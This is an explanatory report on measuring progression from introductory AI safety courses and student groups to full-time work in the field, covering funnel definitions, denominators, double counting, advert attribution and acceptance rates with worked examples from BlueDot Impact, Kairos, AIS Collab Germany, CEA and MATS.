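# Measuring progression from introductory AI safety courses and university groups to full-time work

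## What introductory AI safety courses are and what a funnel measures

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Such harm could come from people misusing AI, from AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, or from people losing control of it. People in the field test AI models for dangerous abilities, look for better ways to train and monitor them, and draft rules for the companies and governments that build or use them.

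BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free introductory courses and claims over 10,000 alumni, estimates that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Courses like BlueDot's and student groups at universities try to raise that number by finding people who have just heard of AI safety and helping them towards a job in it. Measuring their success mostly means counting the people who get such jobs. This is difficult because people drop out, take years to make the move, or pass through several programmes on the way, and some would have found one without any course.

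### Readings and a discussion group

In a typical course, participants read assigned articles each week and then discuss them in a small group with one facilitator who knows the field. In some courses, participants finish with a project of their own.

Many of these courses descend from one that began in Cambridge. BlueDot Impact says in *About us* that it began with reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Around that time, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a curriculum for EA Cambridge, a local group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. He described the course in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the mental work a person can. The course had eight weeks of readings, starting with an optional week on machine learning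 basics. Organisers put participants with similar prior knowledge into groups of four to six, and each group met its facilitator for an hour and a half a week. The core readings for the first full week took about 80 minutes. The early weeks covered reasons to expect danger, and the later weeks mainly covered proposed technical solutions. Participants then had several weeks to work on a project, which they presented at a final session. The round before Ngo's post had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

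Jamie Bernardi, a former machine learning engineer, began running the AI safety course in 2021 while planning to continue his own research. He recalls in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023) that it took him four years to reach the front of the field, and he thought newcomers needed a faster way in. Demand grew until the courses took up most of his time, and in August 2022 he and two colleagues founded BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. BlueDot argued in its launch announcement that many people already had the interest and skills to work on pressing problems but wanted support to start. This premise matters for measurement because people who are already interested are also the most likely to find their own way in.

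BlueDot now runs four courses, in AGI strategy, technical AI safety, the governance of the most advanced AI, and biosecurity. Each takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most people start with the shortest, *AGI Strategy*, which has five units. For each unit, participants read and write for three hours and join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion. The discussions total ten hours, close to the ten and a half hours of weekly meetings in Ngo's version, but participants can now finish in five days. The project has become a separate 30-hour course.

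Courses also change while keeping the same name. BlueDot Impact once listed its governance course at 25 hours and recommended taking AGI Strategy first. The course, *Frontier AI Governance*, now takes about 40 hours and no longer comes with that recommendation. Anyone comparing intakes (the people who begin a course in the same round) should check that they did the same amount of work.

BlueDot Impact's headline totals are also hard to interpret. Its timeline lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, then over 10,000 trained by 2026. Yet around the start of 2024, BlueDot reported that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, more than the 1,300 its timeline lists for 2022 and 2023. The figures may well be compatible, since 2022 could have had more than one round, but an outsider cannot derive one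 from the other. BlueDot also describes the 10,000 as people "trained", as people who have "taken" its courses and as "alumni", which could mean everyone who started or only those who finished.

### Local and university groups

Far more people encounter the curriculum than enrol with BlueDot. At the end of 2023, the organisation estimated that over 100 local groups worldwide were running their own courses on its materials, without much encouragement. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* allows a student society or a group of colleagues to adapt the materials without asking, as long as they credit BlueDot and do not present the course as BlueDot's own. BlueDot invites organisers to email afterwards with the number of people who completed the course and the names of any standout participants. Reporting is optional, so BlueDot's knowledge of these groups depends on which organisers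 choose to email.

Local versions can differ a good deal from the original. Participants in *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by the group MIT AI Alignment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, meet in small sections over eight weeks and have no work to do between meetings. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative opened the autumn of 2026 with an interest meeting on 26 August, where it provided dinner, and set a deadline of 6 September for applications to its introductory programmes in AI safety and AI policy. A student there may first encounter the field at that dinner, while someone who applies to BlueDot may have encountered it years earlier through a podcast or an essay, and nobody has a record of that first contact.

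Supporters of university groups regard them as one of the main ways into the field. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative helps students start new groups in the United States, where it counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities. It cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which university group involvement was the most common influence on their careers. The survey is decent evidence that many people in the field came through such groups, but it can't be used to estimate a member's chance of ending up in the field, because it didn't include members who went on to do something else. The Initiative also has an interest in groups appearing effective, because it exists to start more of them.

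The groups used to get most of their money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university group funding programme and handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024 to bring new talent into the field. Open Philanthropy explained that it still thought highly of the groups, but that organisers did better with more active support than it could give. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced the replacement, a programme for the students who run groups, in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Kairos offered each group an initial $500, longer-term funding based on a budget, and regular calls with an experienced organiser.

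Pathfinder and its forerunner have grown quickly. Kairos reported in 2026 that the programme had gone from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. In autumn 2025 it had described a network growing from a few dozen groups to nearly 100, with more than $1.4 million in grants. These figures don't include the number of students who attended the discussions, which a funnel for university groups would need as its starting point.

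### After the course

Common next steps after an introductory course include short residential workshops and part-time research programmes. Kairos runs workshops for about 30 people at a time and considers them the best way it knows to move people who already understand the subject into full-time work. It also runs SPAR, a part-time programme in which participants work on a research project under a mentor. According to Kairos's *SPAR Spring 2026*, participants typically committed 5 to 20 hours a week and did not need research experience. The latest round received 6,000 applications, and Kairos expected to offer well over 500 places, so perhaps one applicant in ten or twelve gets in.

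Full-time fellowships pay people to do research for several months. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. OpenAI's runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). The next step is a job at an AI company, research non-profit, government institute or think tank. Many people skip steps, and grants let some move straight from an unrelated job to full-time AI safety work.

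Organisations use "fellowship" to mean different things. The Virginia group uses it for an introductory course, Kairos for a scheme that supports student organisers, and Anthropic for a full-time research post. A spreadsheet entry reading "went on to a fellowship" is therefore almost useless without the programme's name.

### The funnel, with an invented example

A funnel is the sequence of stages from first contact to full-time work, with the number of people who reach each one. It is called a funnel because the numbers shrink at every stage. Suppose a student group holds an opening meeting one autumn, runs an eight-week course, and spends the next two years tracking everyone who came.

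| Stage | People | Share of the stage before | Share of first contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to the opening meeting | 200 | n/a | 100% |
| Applied for the course | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| Received an offer | 40 | 67% | 20% |
| Attended at least one session | 32 | 80% | 16% |
| Completed the course | 20 | 63% | 10% |
| Joined a research programme within a year | 6 | 30% | 3% |
| Worked full-time in AI safety within two years | 2 | 33% | 1% |

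Each percentage is a conversion rate, the share of people at one stage who reach a later one. The two people in full-time work are 10% of those who completed the course (2 ÷ 20) and 1% of those who came to the opening meeting (2 ÷ 200). Both rates are correct, but a reader who sees either without its starting group will be misled. Multiplying the step rates gives the overall rate (0.30 × 0.67 × 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.01), but only if everybody at each stage passed through all the earlier ones. If a third student had dropped out in week two and found a job in the field anyway, the group would have to decide whether to count her.

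The table doesn't show the effect of the course. To estimate that, the group needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the course. Suppose one of the two had applied to the research programme before the first meeting and would have joined it anyway, while the other had planned to go into banking. The course would then account for one career, not two. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, and it is rarely as clear as in this example. People would also rarely have done nothing in place of the course. In August 2026, Dillan, a reader of BlueDot's curriculum, offered two unaffiliated groups that would cover the whole curriculum in five one-hour meetings (*Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*). Someone who didn't get a place with BlueDot could have read the same articles there, with half the discussion time, so for that person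 BlueDot's course should be compared with the reading group.

### What people use the figures for

Organisers collect these figures to improve a course, persuade funders and estimate impact, and a figure that is useful for one purpose can be poor for another.

Improving a course requires quick, detailed data from the early stages of the funnel. At the start of 2023, BlueDot did not track attendance or know whether participants were finishing the readings. By the end of the year, participants could tick off each reading, and staff had built a video-call system that recorded attendance. With records like these, an organiser can find the week when people stop turning up, or a discussion group that has shrunk to two, and respond before the course ends, without waiting to see how participants' careers develop.

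Funders want evidence about the last stage of the funnel, when participants move into full-time work. Kairos announced a $50 million commitment from Coefficient Giving in the same post in which it reported finding around 80 people in full-time roles after its programmes. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months, which presumably also helps it recruit applicants. A funder could not use these figures to rank the two organisations, because one is a head count and the other a rate, and each organisation decides which jobs qualify. Even an honest organisation that chooses which stage to publish will tend to pick the one where it looks strong.

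An estimate of impact also has to account for the counterfactual, which is what participants would have done without the course. If the student group fills its next intake with people who already have places in a research programme, more of them will complete the course and more will be in full-time work two years later. The group's funnel will look better, but the course will probably have changed fewer careers than it did the year before.

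A person can also work in the field without benefiting the world. A commenter on Kairos's announcement asked how the organisation would make sure that the people it trains do not simply help AI companies move faster, since better safety work may also allow more capable systems to be developed faster. A university group organiser replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, and that safety is so much smaller a field that training one safety researcher is probably worth it even if it means accidentally training one capabilities researcher. The first commenter was not satisfied and wanted a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs in which they think they are making matters worse. Conversion rates cannot settle this disagreement, but it affects how they are calculated, because whoever builds the funnel has to decide whether a job at an AI company belongs in the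 last row.

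## Defining the stages and choosing the denominator

A group has to settle several questions before it counts anyone, including whether a job at an AI company belongs in the last row of the funnel. Each row needs a definition clear enough that two people working separately from the same records would put the same names in it. "Attended at least one discussion meeting" meets this standard, but "engaged with AI safety" doesn't, because one organiser will include a student who reads a newsletter and another won't.

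A workable definition names an act that somebody could observe, the date of the act and the source that records it. The invented student group from the previous section might write its definitions like this:

| Stage | Act | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Submitted the application form | Day of submission | Form responses |
| Offered a place | Received an offer | Day of the offer | Admissions spreadsheet |
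| Starter | Attended at least one meeting | First meeting attended | Attendance log |
| Completer | Attended at least six of eight meetings | Sixth meeting attended | Attendance log |
| Serious engagement | Began a research programme on the group's list | First day of the programme | Participant's email or the programme's website |
| Full-time work | Began a job that meets the group's written criteria | First day of the job | Public career profile |

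Without dates, the group could not tell how many people joined a research programme within a year, or that one of them had joined before the course began. The source matters because sources can disagree or become unavailable. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and courses and supports local groups in the effective altruism movement, counts people as "actualizing impact" if they took part in its programmes in the previous three calendar years and, according to public LinkedIn data, held a high-impact job this year. In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) had to extrapolate growth for 2025 from earlier months because a problem at CEA's data vendor cut off the LinkedIn data that November.

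An observable act can still be a poor proxy for what the organiser cares about. CEA places people who attend EA Global, its main conference, in a tier called "Committing to Impact". Li and colleagues concede that attending doesn't amount to commitment, but they use it because the conference's admissions criteria roughly match their idea of a committed person. They expect to misclassify many individuals, such as a committed person who skips a year. These errors are tolerable for following a trend, but not for deciding whom to invite to a workshop.

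Two organisers can easily test a definition by classifying the same twenty people without conferring. If they disagree about three of the twenty, the definition needs rewriting.

### One record for each person

People skip stages, like the student who left the invented course in week two and found a job in the field anyway. Three of the 32 starters (9%) are in full-time work if the group counts her, but she isn't one of the 20 completers, of whom two (10%) are in full-time work. If the group assumes that anyone who reaches a late stage must have passed through the earlier ones, it will count her as a twenty-first completer, and the share of completers in full-time work will rise to 14% (3 ÷ 21) even though she dropped out.

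CEA counts anyone who qualifies for a later tier in a given year in all the earlier tiers too. This suits CEA because its tiers are meant to measure how involved a person is, and someone committed enough for the later tiers is presumably also exploring. Completing a course, however, is a specific event, so if someone skipped it, it is safer to leave that stage blank and calculate each rate only among people who have a date for the earlier stage.

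The same rule covers people who enter late. Someone who joins in week three counts as a starter with a later start date. Someone who first meets the group through a research programme should also have a record, but should be excluded from the course's conversion rates because she never took the course.

Some people also take more than one course, so adding up results by course can count them twice. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 29% of students in that summer programme on machine learning and safety had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. If 30 people complete a group's technical course and 20 complete its policy course, including eight who complete both, the group has 50 completions but only 42 completers. If six of the 42 find full-time work, and three of those six completed both courses, adding up the two courses' results gives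 nine careers instead of six, and a rate of 18% (9 ÷ 50) instead of 14% (6 ÷ 42).

Published totals often leave it unclear whether repeat participants are counted more than once. The page for the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week programme on improving the long-term future, reports 2,361 applicants and over 1,000 participants across eleven rounds of various AI safety courses, but doesn't specify whether someone who took part in three rounds counts once or three times.

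Adding up participation counts can count many people more than once. CEA's "Actively Involved" tier covers six kinds of activity, such as attending a regional conference or graduating from an online course, and the counts for 2025 add up to about 8,000. Another 4,900 people belong to the tier because they qualified for a higher one. That makes about 12,900 entries, but Li and colleagues report about 10,000 people, so about 2,900 entries must be repeats. CEA can remove many of these because it keeps a shared database of people across its programmes. Where it has no names, as with website visitors, it relies on what Li and colleagues call educated guesses about duplication.

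A small group can manage with two spreadsheets, one with a row for each person and one with a row for each course a person took. The usual difficulty is matching records to people. A student who applies with a university email address and later joins a research programme with a personal one will look like two people, one of whom dropped out, so the first form should ask for an email address the student will keep after graduating.

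### Two rounds of a course in Germany

AIS Collab Germany has published unusually complete figures for two rounds of an introductory course, one in winter 2023 and one in summer 2024. Most of the discussion groups met online, and the project was optional.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Accepted | not given as a count | 82 |
| Starters (at least one session) | 63 | 60 |
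| Completers | 30 | 38 |
| Starters as a share of applicants | 53% | 72% |
| Completers as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
| Completers as a share of starters | 48% | 63% |

The winter completion rate is either 25% or 48%, depending on the denominator, the group over which the organiser calculates it. An organiser who wants to know whether the meetings hold people's interest should divide by starters, because people who never came had no chance to judge the meetings. Someone deciding how many places to offer should divide by people accepted. The rate among applicants also depends on advertising and admissions policy, so it may fall when a group advertises more widely, even if the course is just as good. In summer the choice between applicants and people accepted made no difference, since the organisers turned away only one person, but in spring 2025 they turned away 60 of 372.

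In early 2025, AI Safety Collab, the international programme that coordinates such courses for local groups, advertised a "63% completion rate" to prospective organisers without giving a denominator. The figure matches Germany's summer round, in which 38 of 60 starters completed the course. Those 38 were 46% of the people accepted. In December 2025, AI Safety Collab advertised 54% for "recent cohorts", again without a denominator, while recruiting for a course that had been shortened from eight weeks to four plus an orientation week.

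Weekly attendance in Germany fell from about 90% to about 40% by the eighth week of the winter round. In summer it began at 78%, dropped to 38% around weeks six and seven, and ended at 48%. AIS Collab Germany doesn't state the base of these percentages, but it was almost certainly starters, because 90% of the winter applicants would be 106 people and only 63 ever attended. If so, about 23 people attended in the summer week with the lowest attendance, and at least 15 of the 38 completers missed it.

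The completion requirement therefore matters, but the German organisers count "successful" completions without saying what success required. *AI Safety Courses*, a page by the AI Safety Atlas, whose free textbook the international programme now uses, lists common requirements for a certificate: attending at least 80% of sessions, doing the reading, taking part in discussion, and submitting a final project or an equivalent. Participants in the German summer round submitted two projects, so requiring one might have removed nearly all of the 38 completers from the table without anyone having learned less. How organisers record sessions also matters, but better records would not settle which completion rule to apply.

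Survey results have yet another denominator, the number of people who replied. AIS Collab Germany says that about a quarter of participants in each round planned to pursue a career related to AI safety, but only about 18 of the 63 winter starters (29%) and about 8 of the 60 summer starters (13%) answered the survey. The summer figure therefore represents about two people. The organisers call the results indicative, and "a quarter of those who replied" would be a more exact label.

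The organisers also estimate that they spent 9 to 10 hours per completer, which implies 270 to 300 hours in winter and 342 to 380 in summer. Per starter, that is under 5 hours in winter and about 6 in summer. An organiser can also lower the hours or money spent per completer by relaxing the completion rule. The figure depends just as much on which spending is counted. In a comment on CEA's growth figures, James Herbert of EA Netherlands divided his group's spending by 87 completions of its introductory programme. He got about €149 per completion when he counted only the programme and its direct advertising, and about €471 when he added a brand agency and staff time spent on raising awareness.

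### A definition that moved

AIS Collab Germany reports that 76% of accepted applicants (236 of 312) became active participants in spring 2025, up from 73% (60 of 82) in summer 2024. But the definition of an active participant changed from someone who had attended at least one session to someone whom the organisers had assigned to a discussion group, whether or not they ever attended.

About 228 of the 236 people assigned to groups in 2025 (97%) would have had to attend at least one session for the rate to match 2024's under the 2024 definition. Turnout that high would be unusual, so the true rate probably fell. The organisers could check by counting the people who attended at least once in 2025, or by looking up how many people they assigned to groups in 2024.

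Other numbers have been reported for the same round. The AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* page says the programme serves "300+ students", which fits the 312 people accepted, while the Atlas's list of courses gives 236 participants. The German organisers describe about fivefold growth since summer 2024, although applicants grew 4.5 times and acceptances 3.8 times. Probably nobody meant to mislead, but people tend to use whichever number is at hand, and "students" or "participants" can describe people at almost any stage.

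Publishing the counts next to the percentages lets readers correct this sort of mistake. Li and colleagues report 209% growth in graduates of introductory courses at the universities in a CEA pilot programme, but they also report the counts, which rose from 113 to 235, an increase of 108%. The larger figure is roughly the new total as a percentage of the old one.

When a definition has to change, the organiser should calculate the progression rate for at least one round under both the old and new definitions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different rate reflects a change in the course or just the new definition.

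### Using the funnel to find a weak stage

The number of completers is the number of applicants multiplied by the conversion rate at each step:

completers = applicants × (starters ÷ applicants) × (completers ÷ starters)

This gives 118 × 0.53 × 0.48 = 30 completions for winter 2023 and 83 × 0.72 × 0.63 = 38 for summer 2024. The number of applicants fell by 30% between the two rounds, but completions rose because the share of applicants who turned up grew by a factor of 1.35 and the share of starters who completed grew by a factor of 1.33.

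Businesses use a sales funnel in the same way. CEA's *The Funnel Model* gives the example of a company with a slick payment process and no visitors to its website, which should work on attracting visitors. In the winter round in Germany, 63 people started the course and another 55 applied but never came. Raising either turnout or the completion rate to the following summer's level would have produced about the same number of completers. If 73% of applicants had turned up, as 73% of those accepted did that summer, the course would have had 86 starters, and about 41 would have finished at the winter completion rate. With the same 63 starters and the summer's completion rate of 63%, about 40 would have finished. The choice between the two stages therefore depends on which takes fewer resources to improve.

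The estimate of 41 is probably too high. It assumes that the 23 extra starters would have completed at the same rate as those who came without extra persuasion, but someone who needs three reminders to attend a first meeting is more likely to miss later ones. The total would be about 35 if the extra starters completed at half the usual rate, and still 30 if none of them completed.

How far the estimate falls short depends on why people didn't attend. The German organisers recommend asking applicants for their availability in advance and grouping them by shared time slots, which suggests that inconvenient meeting times may have been part of the problem. A keen student whose group clashed with her lectures might otherwise be as likely as anyone to complete the course. Turnout and the completion rate were both higher in summer, which is mildly reassuring, but the mix of courses had also changed.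 Half of the winter completers had taken the governance course, compared with six of the 38 summer completers. To get a better estimate, organisers could email the people who didn't come and ask why.

The stage with the lowest rate isn't always the one to fix. Kairos's part-time research programme turns away most of its applicants, so a course whose completers rarely get in may still be teaching them well. Gains at one stage can also bring losses at another. The German organisers propose mandatory exercises and stricter requirements for certificates, which might produce better-prepared completers but fewer of them, so the course would look worse if judged by its completion rate alone.

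### When a few people matter most

Multiplying rates counts everyone who reaches the last stage equally, though some may do far more good than others. CEA's *A three-factor model of community building* treats the good a person does as the product of three factors: their resources (skills as well as money), the share of those resources they devote to helping others, and how effectively they use that share. For example, someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives 10% of it to a charity that provides a year of healthy life for every $1,000 produces five such years annually. CEA thinks each factor varies more than tenfold among people in effective altruism. Because the factors multiply, some people could be expected to do a thousand times as much good as others.

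If even a small part of that is true of AI safety, the average conversion rate can rank courses in the wrong order. Suppose two courses have 40 completers each. Eight from the first find work in the field, and each contributes one unit of useful research. Three from the second do so, and one of them contributes 50 units. The first course's conversion rate is 20% and the second's is about 8%, but the second has produced more than six times as much research.

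The thousandfold figure is much less solid than the general point. CEA supports it with differences in pay, the citation records of leading academics and its own views about which causes matter most. Much of the spread comes from donations and choice of cause, which vary less among people who all work on AI safety. CEA also admits that luck plays a large part in success, that exceptional people are hard to pick out early, and that people who already do a great deal may be harder to help. A course that accepted only people who looked brilliant at 19 would probably lose some of its best people. A more modest response is to publish, beside the rate, a short account of what the people in the last row went on to do. An intake of 30 may contain no exceptional people, so it also makes sense to look at several intakes before calling a course weak.

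### Circles instead of a funnel

Some student organisers read CEA's writing on funnels early on. Cullen O'Keefe, as president of Harvard's effective altruism student group, listed the funnel and three-factor posts among the texts to read before his own plan for the group. CEA's *The Concentric Circles model* also describes the same community, arranging people in six rings, from an outer audience that hasn't yet engaged, through followers, participants and contributors, to a core and finally a leadership. Followers have typically spent a couple of hours on effective altruism, participants a couple of days, and contributors weeks or months. People in the core have dedicated their careers to it.

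CEA's *Models of Community Building* describes the circles as the funnel seen from above. The circles show where people are, while the funnel is a plan for moving them inwards. CEA used the circles mainly to discuss whom an event or article was for. They are good for that but much worse for counting, because two organisers could easily place the same student in different rings. A person's ring depends on their familiarity with the ideas, willingness to act and involvement in the community, and CEA says that a precise definition would be impossible.

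The circles also don't show the impact of people who do a lot of good at a distance from the community. CEA's example is Bill Gates, who has probably had more impact than nearly everyone in effective altruism but isn't part of its core. In AI safety, a civil servant who took one course, never came to another event and now writes rules for AI companies would be in an outer circle, even though she has the kind of job the course was meant to lead to.

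A funnel with full-time work as its last row would include her but obscure other people's paths. Agarwalla and Khandelwal object that CEA's funnel assumes steady movement in one direction and omits people who leave, as well as active members who may never reach the end. In about 22 interviews from 2019, they spoke to one person, whom they call Edward, who had come across effective altruism by 2011 but only became seriously involved in 2018. Another interviewee, Carla, had worked as a technical AI researcher but found that it didn't suit her and turned towards therapy work. A funnel that counts everyone who has ever worked in the field would still include Carla in its last row.

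The interviews can't show how common such paths are, because all the interviewees were considering or making a career change, and people doing so are likely to have complicated histories. Agarwalla and Khandelwal prefer to follow each person's own path, but they accept that this gives a noisier picture that is harder to base decisions on. They also accept that a funnel suits an organisation recruiting people or a group whose members follow similar, linear paths. A funnel therefore suits an introductory course from the application form to the last meeting, but a dated history of each person is more useful for the years afterwards, when paths are much less similar and linear.

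CEA's current tiers fall between the two pictures. They resemble the circles, but CEA defines most of them by observable acts and sorts people afresh each year using only what they did that year, so a person can move outwards as well as inwards. Yearly totals don't show how many people moved between tiers, though. The "Actively Involved" tier grew from about 8,000 people in 2024 to 10,000 in 2025. Perhaps 2,000 people joined and nobody left, or perhaps 5,000 joined and 3,000 left, and the two cases would call for quite different responses. An organiser who keeps one dated record for each person can tell which happened.

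## Counting first contacts and applications

An organiser can start a dated record for a person only once that person gives a name. Before then, the organiser can count impressions and clicks, but not people. An impression is one display of an advert, so someone who scrolls past the same advert ten times adds ten impressions. Someone who clicks once on a phone and again on a laptop will usually look like two visitors.

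Event sign-ups, mailing-list entries and applications are the first records that include people's names. Some students who sign up for an opening meeting won't come, so a group needs a sign-in sheet at the door as well as the sign-up form. Mailing lists include people who lost interest years ago, so the number who joined this term is more useful than the total.

One person can send several applications, so the number of applications can exceed the number of applicants. SPAR, Kairos's part-time research programme, lets people apply to more than one project, and mentors assess each application separately. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If 100 people each apply to five projects and 20 get in, the acceptance rate is 20% of people but 4% of applications.

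Application counts also include people who have applied before. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, or 2,203 after it removed duplicates. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% came from people who had applied in an earlier round, so roughly 1,630 people were applying for the first time.

### Recording where people came from

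An organiser can put a different tag in each link to the application form. The tag, usually called a UTM parameter, is text at the end of the web address that identifies where a visitor came from, such as a LinkedIn advert or a department's newsletter. Former participants can pass on a personal referral code or link, so that a new applicant's record shows who referred them. The form can also ask where the applicant heard about the course.

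BlueDot Impact used both tags and a question on the application form for its June 2024 AI alignment course. Tags alone can undercount or overcount the applications an advert brings in. They miss someone who sees the advert and applies a week later through a search engine, and if someone sends a tagged link to a friend who applies, they count the friend as another applicant from the advert. The platforms' own counts were worse. LinkedIn didn't count applicants in the European Economic Area, Twitter's tracking didn't work at all, and Reddit reported far fewer applications than BlueDot recorded, perhaps because many Reddit users run ad blockers.

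Tags and codes both miss a recommendation that a friend made months earlier. This is a large gap for BlueDot. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, used answers on the form to estimate that about 51% of its applicants, and 60% of those accepted, had come on someone else's recommendation.

When an applicant mentioned both a friend and an advert, BlueDot divided the credit. Someone who clicked a LinkedIn advert but had already heard of the course from a friend counted as 0.7 of an applicant for LinkedIn. The 0.7 is a judgement, and crediting only the first or only the last contact would have given a different figure.

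Answers on the form can also be too vague to use. Over three months in 2024, 125 applicants wrote only that they had heard about a course from LinkedIn, which could mean an advert or a colleague's post. BlueDot's staff disagreed about how to count these applicants, so they surveyed them, as Jones (2024) describes in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen a post, 15 had seen an advert, six had come through something else on LinkedIn and four couldn't remember. Jones concluded that adverts accounted for at least 32% (15 of the 47 who could remember). "At least" is too strong, because 74 people didn't reply. If none of them had come through an advert, the share would be 12% (15 of 125), and if all of them had, it would be 71%.

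Course organisers can prevent much of this confusion by asking on the form where applicants first heard of the course and, separately, what led them to apply now. The answer options should list adverts and posts separately.

### What BlueDot's adverts bought in 2024

At the start of 2023 BlueDot Impact did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. By June 2024 it was advertising on five platforms, including Blind, a forum for people in the technology industry, and DEV, a community of software developers. Jones (2024) published the costs in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. The last column below comes from dividing the cost of an application by the cost of a click.

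| Platform | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 | about 45 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 | about 700 |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | none accepted | about 1,400 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | none accepted | about 9,000 |
| DEV | £9.73 | no applications | none accepted | n/a |

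These prices are more than two years old, so they are a poor basis for a budget, but they show that the price of a click can be a poor guide to the price of an application. A click from Reddit cost about a tenth as much as one from LinkedIn, but an application cost about 21 times as much, and BlueDot accepted none of the applicants from Reddit. The price per Reddit application is imprecise, since BlueDot probably received very few applications at that price. BlueDot thought its own ad text was partly to blame for the poor results, because text matters more than pictures on Reddit.

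A small advertising test can easily produce no applications by chance. BlueDot Impact paid DEV $1,000 for 100,000 impressions and calculated that a campaign of this size should bring about 200 clicks, eight visits to the application form and 1.2 applications. It got no applications, but there was about a 30% chance of that even if the estimate was right. It also got no visits to the form, which is stronger evidence that something was wrong, because a campaign expected to bring eight visits would almost never bring none. DEV later told BlueDot that similar campaigns had drawn clicks at twice the rate, so the problem may have been the advert.

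Clicks are still useful for comparing adverts because they are much more numerous than applications. BlueDot Impact called cost per click a "lossy proxy" for the people it wanted, but used it to compare advert designs on LinkedIn. At LinkedIn's prices, getting ten applications for each of two designs would have cost about £1,500, enough for about 900 clicks.

An advert can attract clicks from the wrong people. For its August 2024 governance course, which received over 1,100 applications, BlueDot Impact tried an advert that promoted the certificate. It was the cheapest on LinkedIn per impression, click and application, but its applicants had among the lowest acceptance rates. BlueDot also had doubts about advertising to university students, who were much cheaper to reach than professionals. In its experience, undergraduates attended less, submitted weaker projects and were less likely to go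 on to work in the field.

An organiser can also estimate the advertising cost per high-quality project. In the June 2024 round, 28% of participants submitted a project that BlueDot rated as high-quality. Dividing LinkedIn's cost per accepted applicant by that rate gives about £813 (£227.59 ÷ 0.28). This assumes that everyone BlueDot accepted took part, and that people who came through LinkedIn adverts submitted high-quality projects at the same rate as other participants.

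Both assumptions are doubtful. In the March round, a third of the people recruited through LinkedIn adverts dropped out, compared with 17% of all participants, and none of the LinkedIn recruits submitted a high-quality project. These results may be too pessimistic a guide, because the group was small and BlueDot had improved its adverts by June. But if 73% of those accepted had turned up, as in the German course that summer, the cost would have been about £1,110. If those who turned up were also half as likely as other participants to submit a high-quality project, it would have been about £2,230.

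The £813 also excludes staff time and is calculated as if none of the recruits would have applied otherwise. People already working on AI safety told BlueDot they had seen its adverts on Twitter and Reddit, so some of the money was spent reaching people who knew the field. If a third of the people accepted through LinkedIn would have applied anyway, each additional high-quality project would have cost about £1,220.

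### What an acceptance rate measures

The acceptance rate is the share of applicants who receive an offer. It works reasonably well for comparing sources within a single round, when the same staff apply roughly the same standard to everyone. In March 2024 BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong, an online forum with many posts on AI safety, and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. It accepted 15% of those from Rational Animations, a video channel, and 14% of those from LinkedIn adverts. Jones suspects that readers of LessWrong and 80,000 Hours were more likely to share BlueDot's view of the problem and to have thought about how they might help.

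A source with a low acceptance rate can still be useful. The few people BlueDot accepted from Rational Animations were the most likely of any group to miss no more than one session. Staff also later looked up some rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. These cases are reason enough not to treat the acceptance rate as a measure of talent.

Comparisons between rounds are less reliable. Going by the costs in the table, the acceptance rate for applicants from LinkedIn adverts rose from 14% in March to about 33% in June. BlueDot had changed the adverts, but it had also changed the application form. Afterwards it published *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*, which found that 54% of those rejected in June had been too vague about how they would have an impact, and another 35% had misunderstood the course's focus. Someone who reads this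 advice may get in with the same skills as someone rejected in June.

Acceptance rates also depend on the number of places. For summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. If only 1,296 people had applied, as in the previous round, the same 126 offers would have given a rate of 9.7%.

Changes in admission criteria can also affect figures for much later stages. BlueDot Impact now rejects more than half of applications to its AGI Strategy course and looks for people who are already taking action, such as by applying for roles or talking to people in the field. Selecting such people may by itself raise later conversion rates, so organisers should keep each round's written criteria alongside the number of offers.

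### Reading a rise in applications

Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026. Kairos reports that many of the additional applications were weaker, and that the number of strong ones also grew, but more slowly. It doesn't give figures for quality. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the 2,400 applications and 12% of the 6,000 were strong, the number of strong applications would have grown by 50%, from 480 to 720, while the total grew by 150%.

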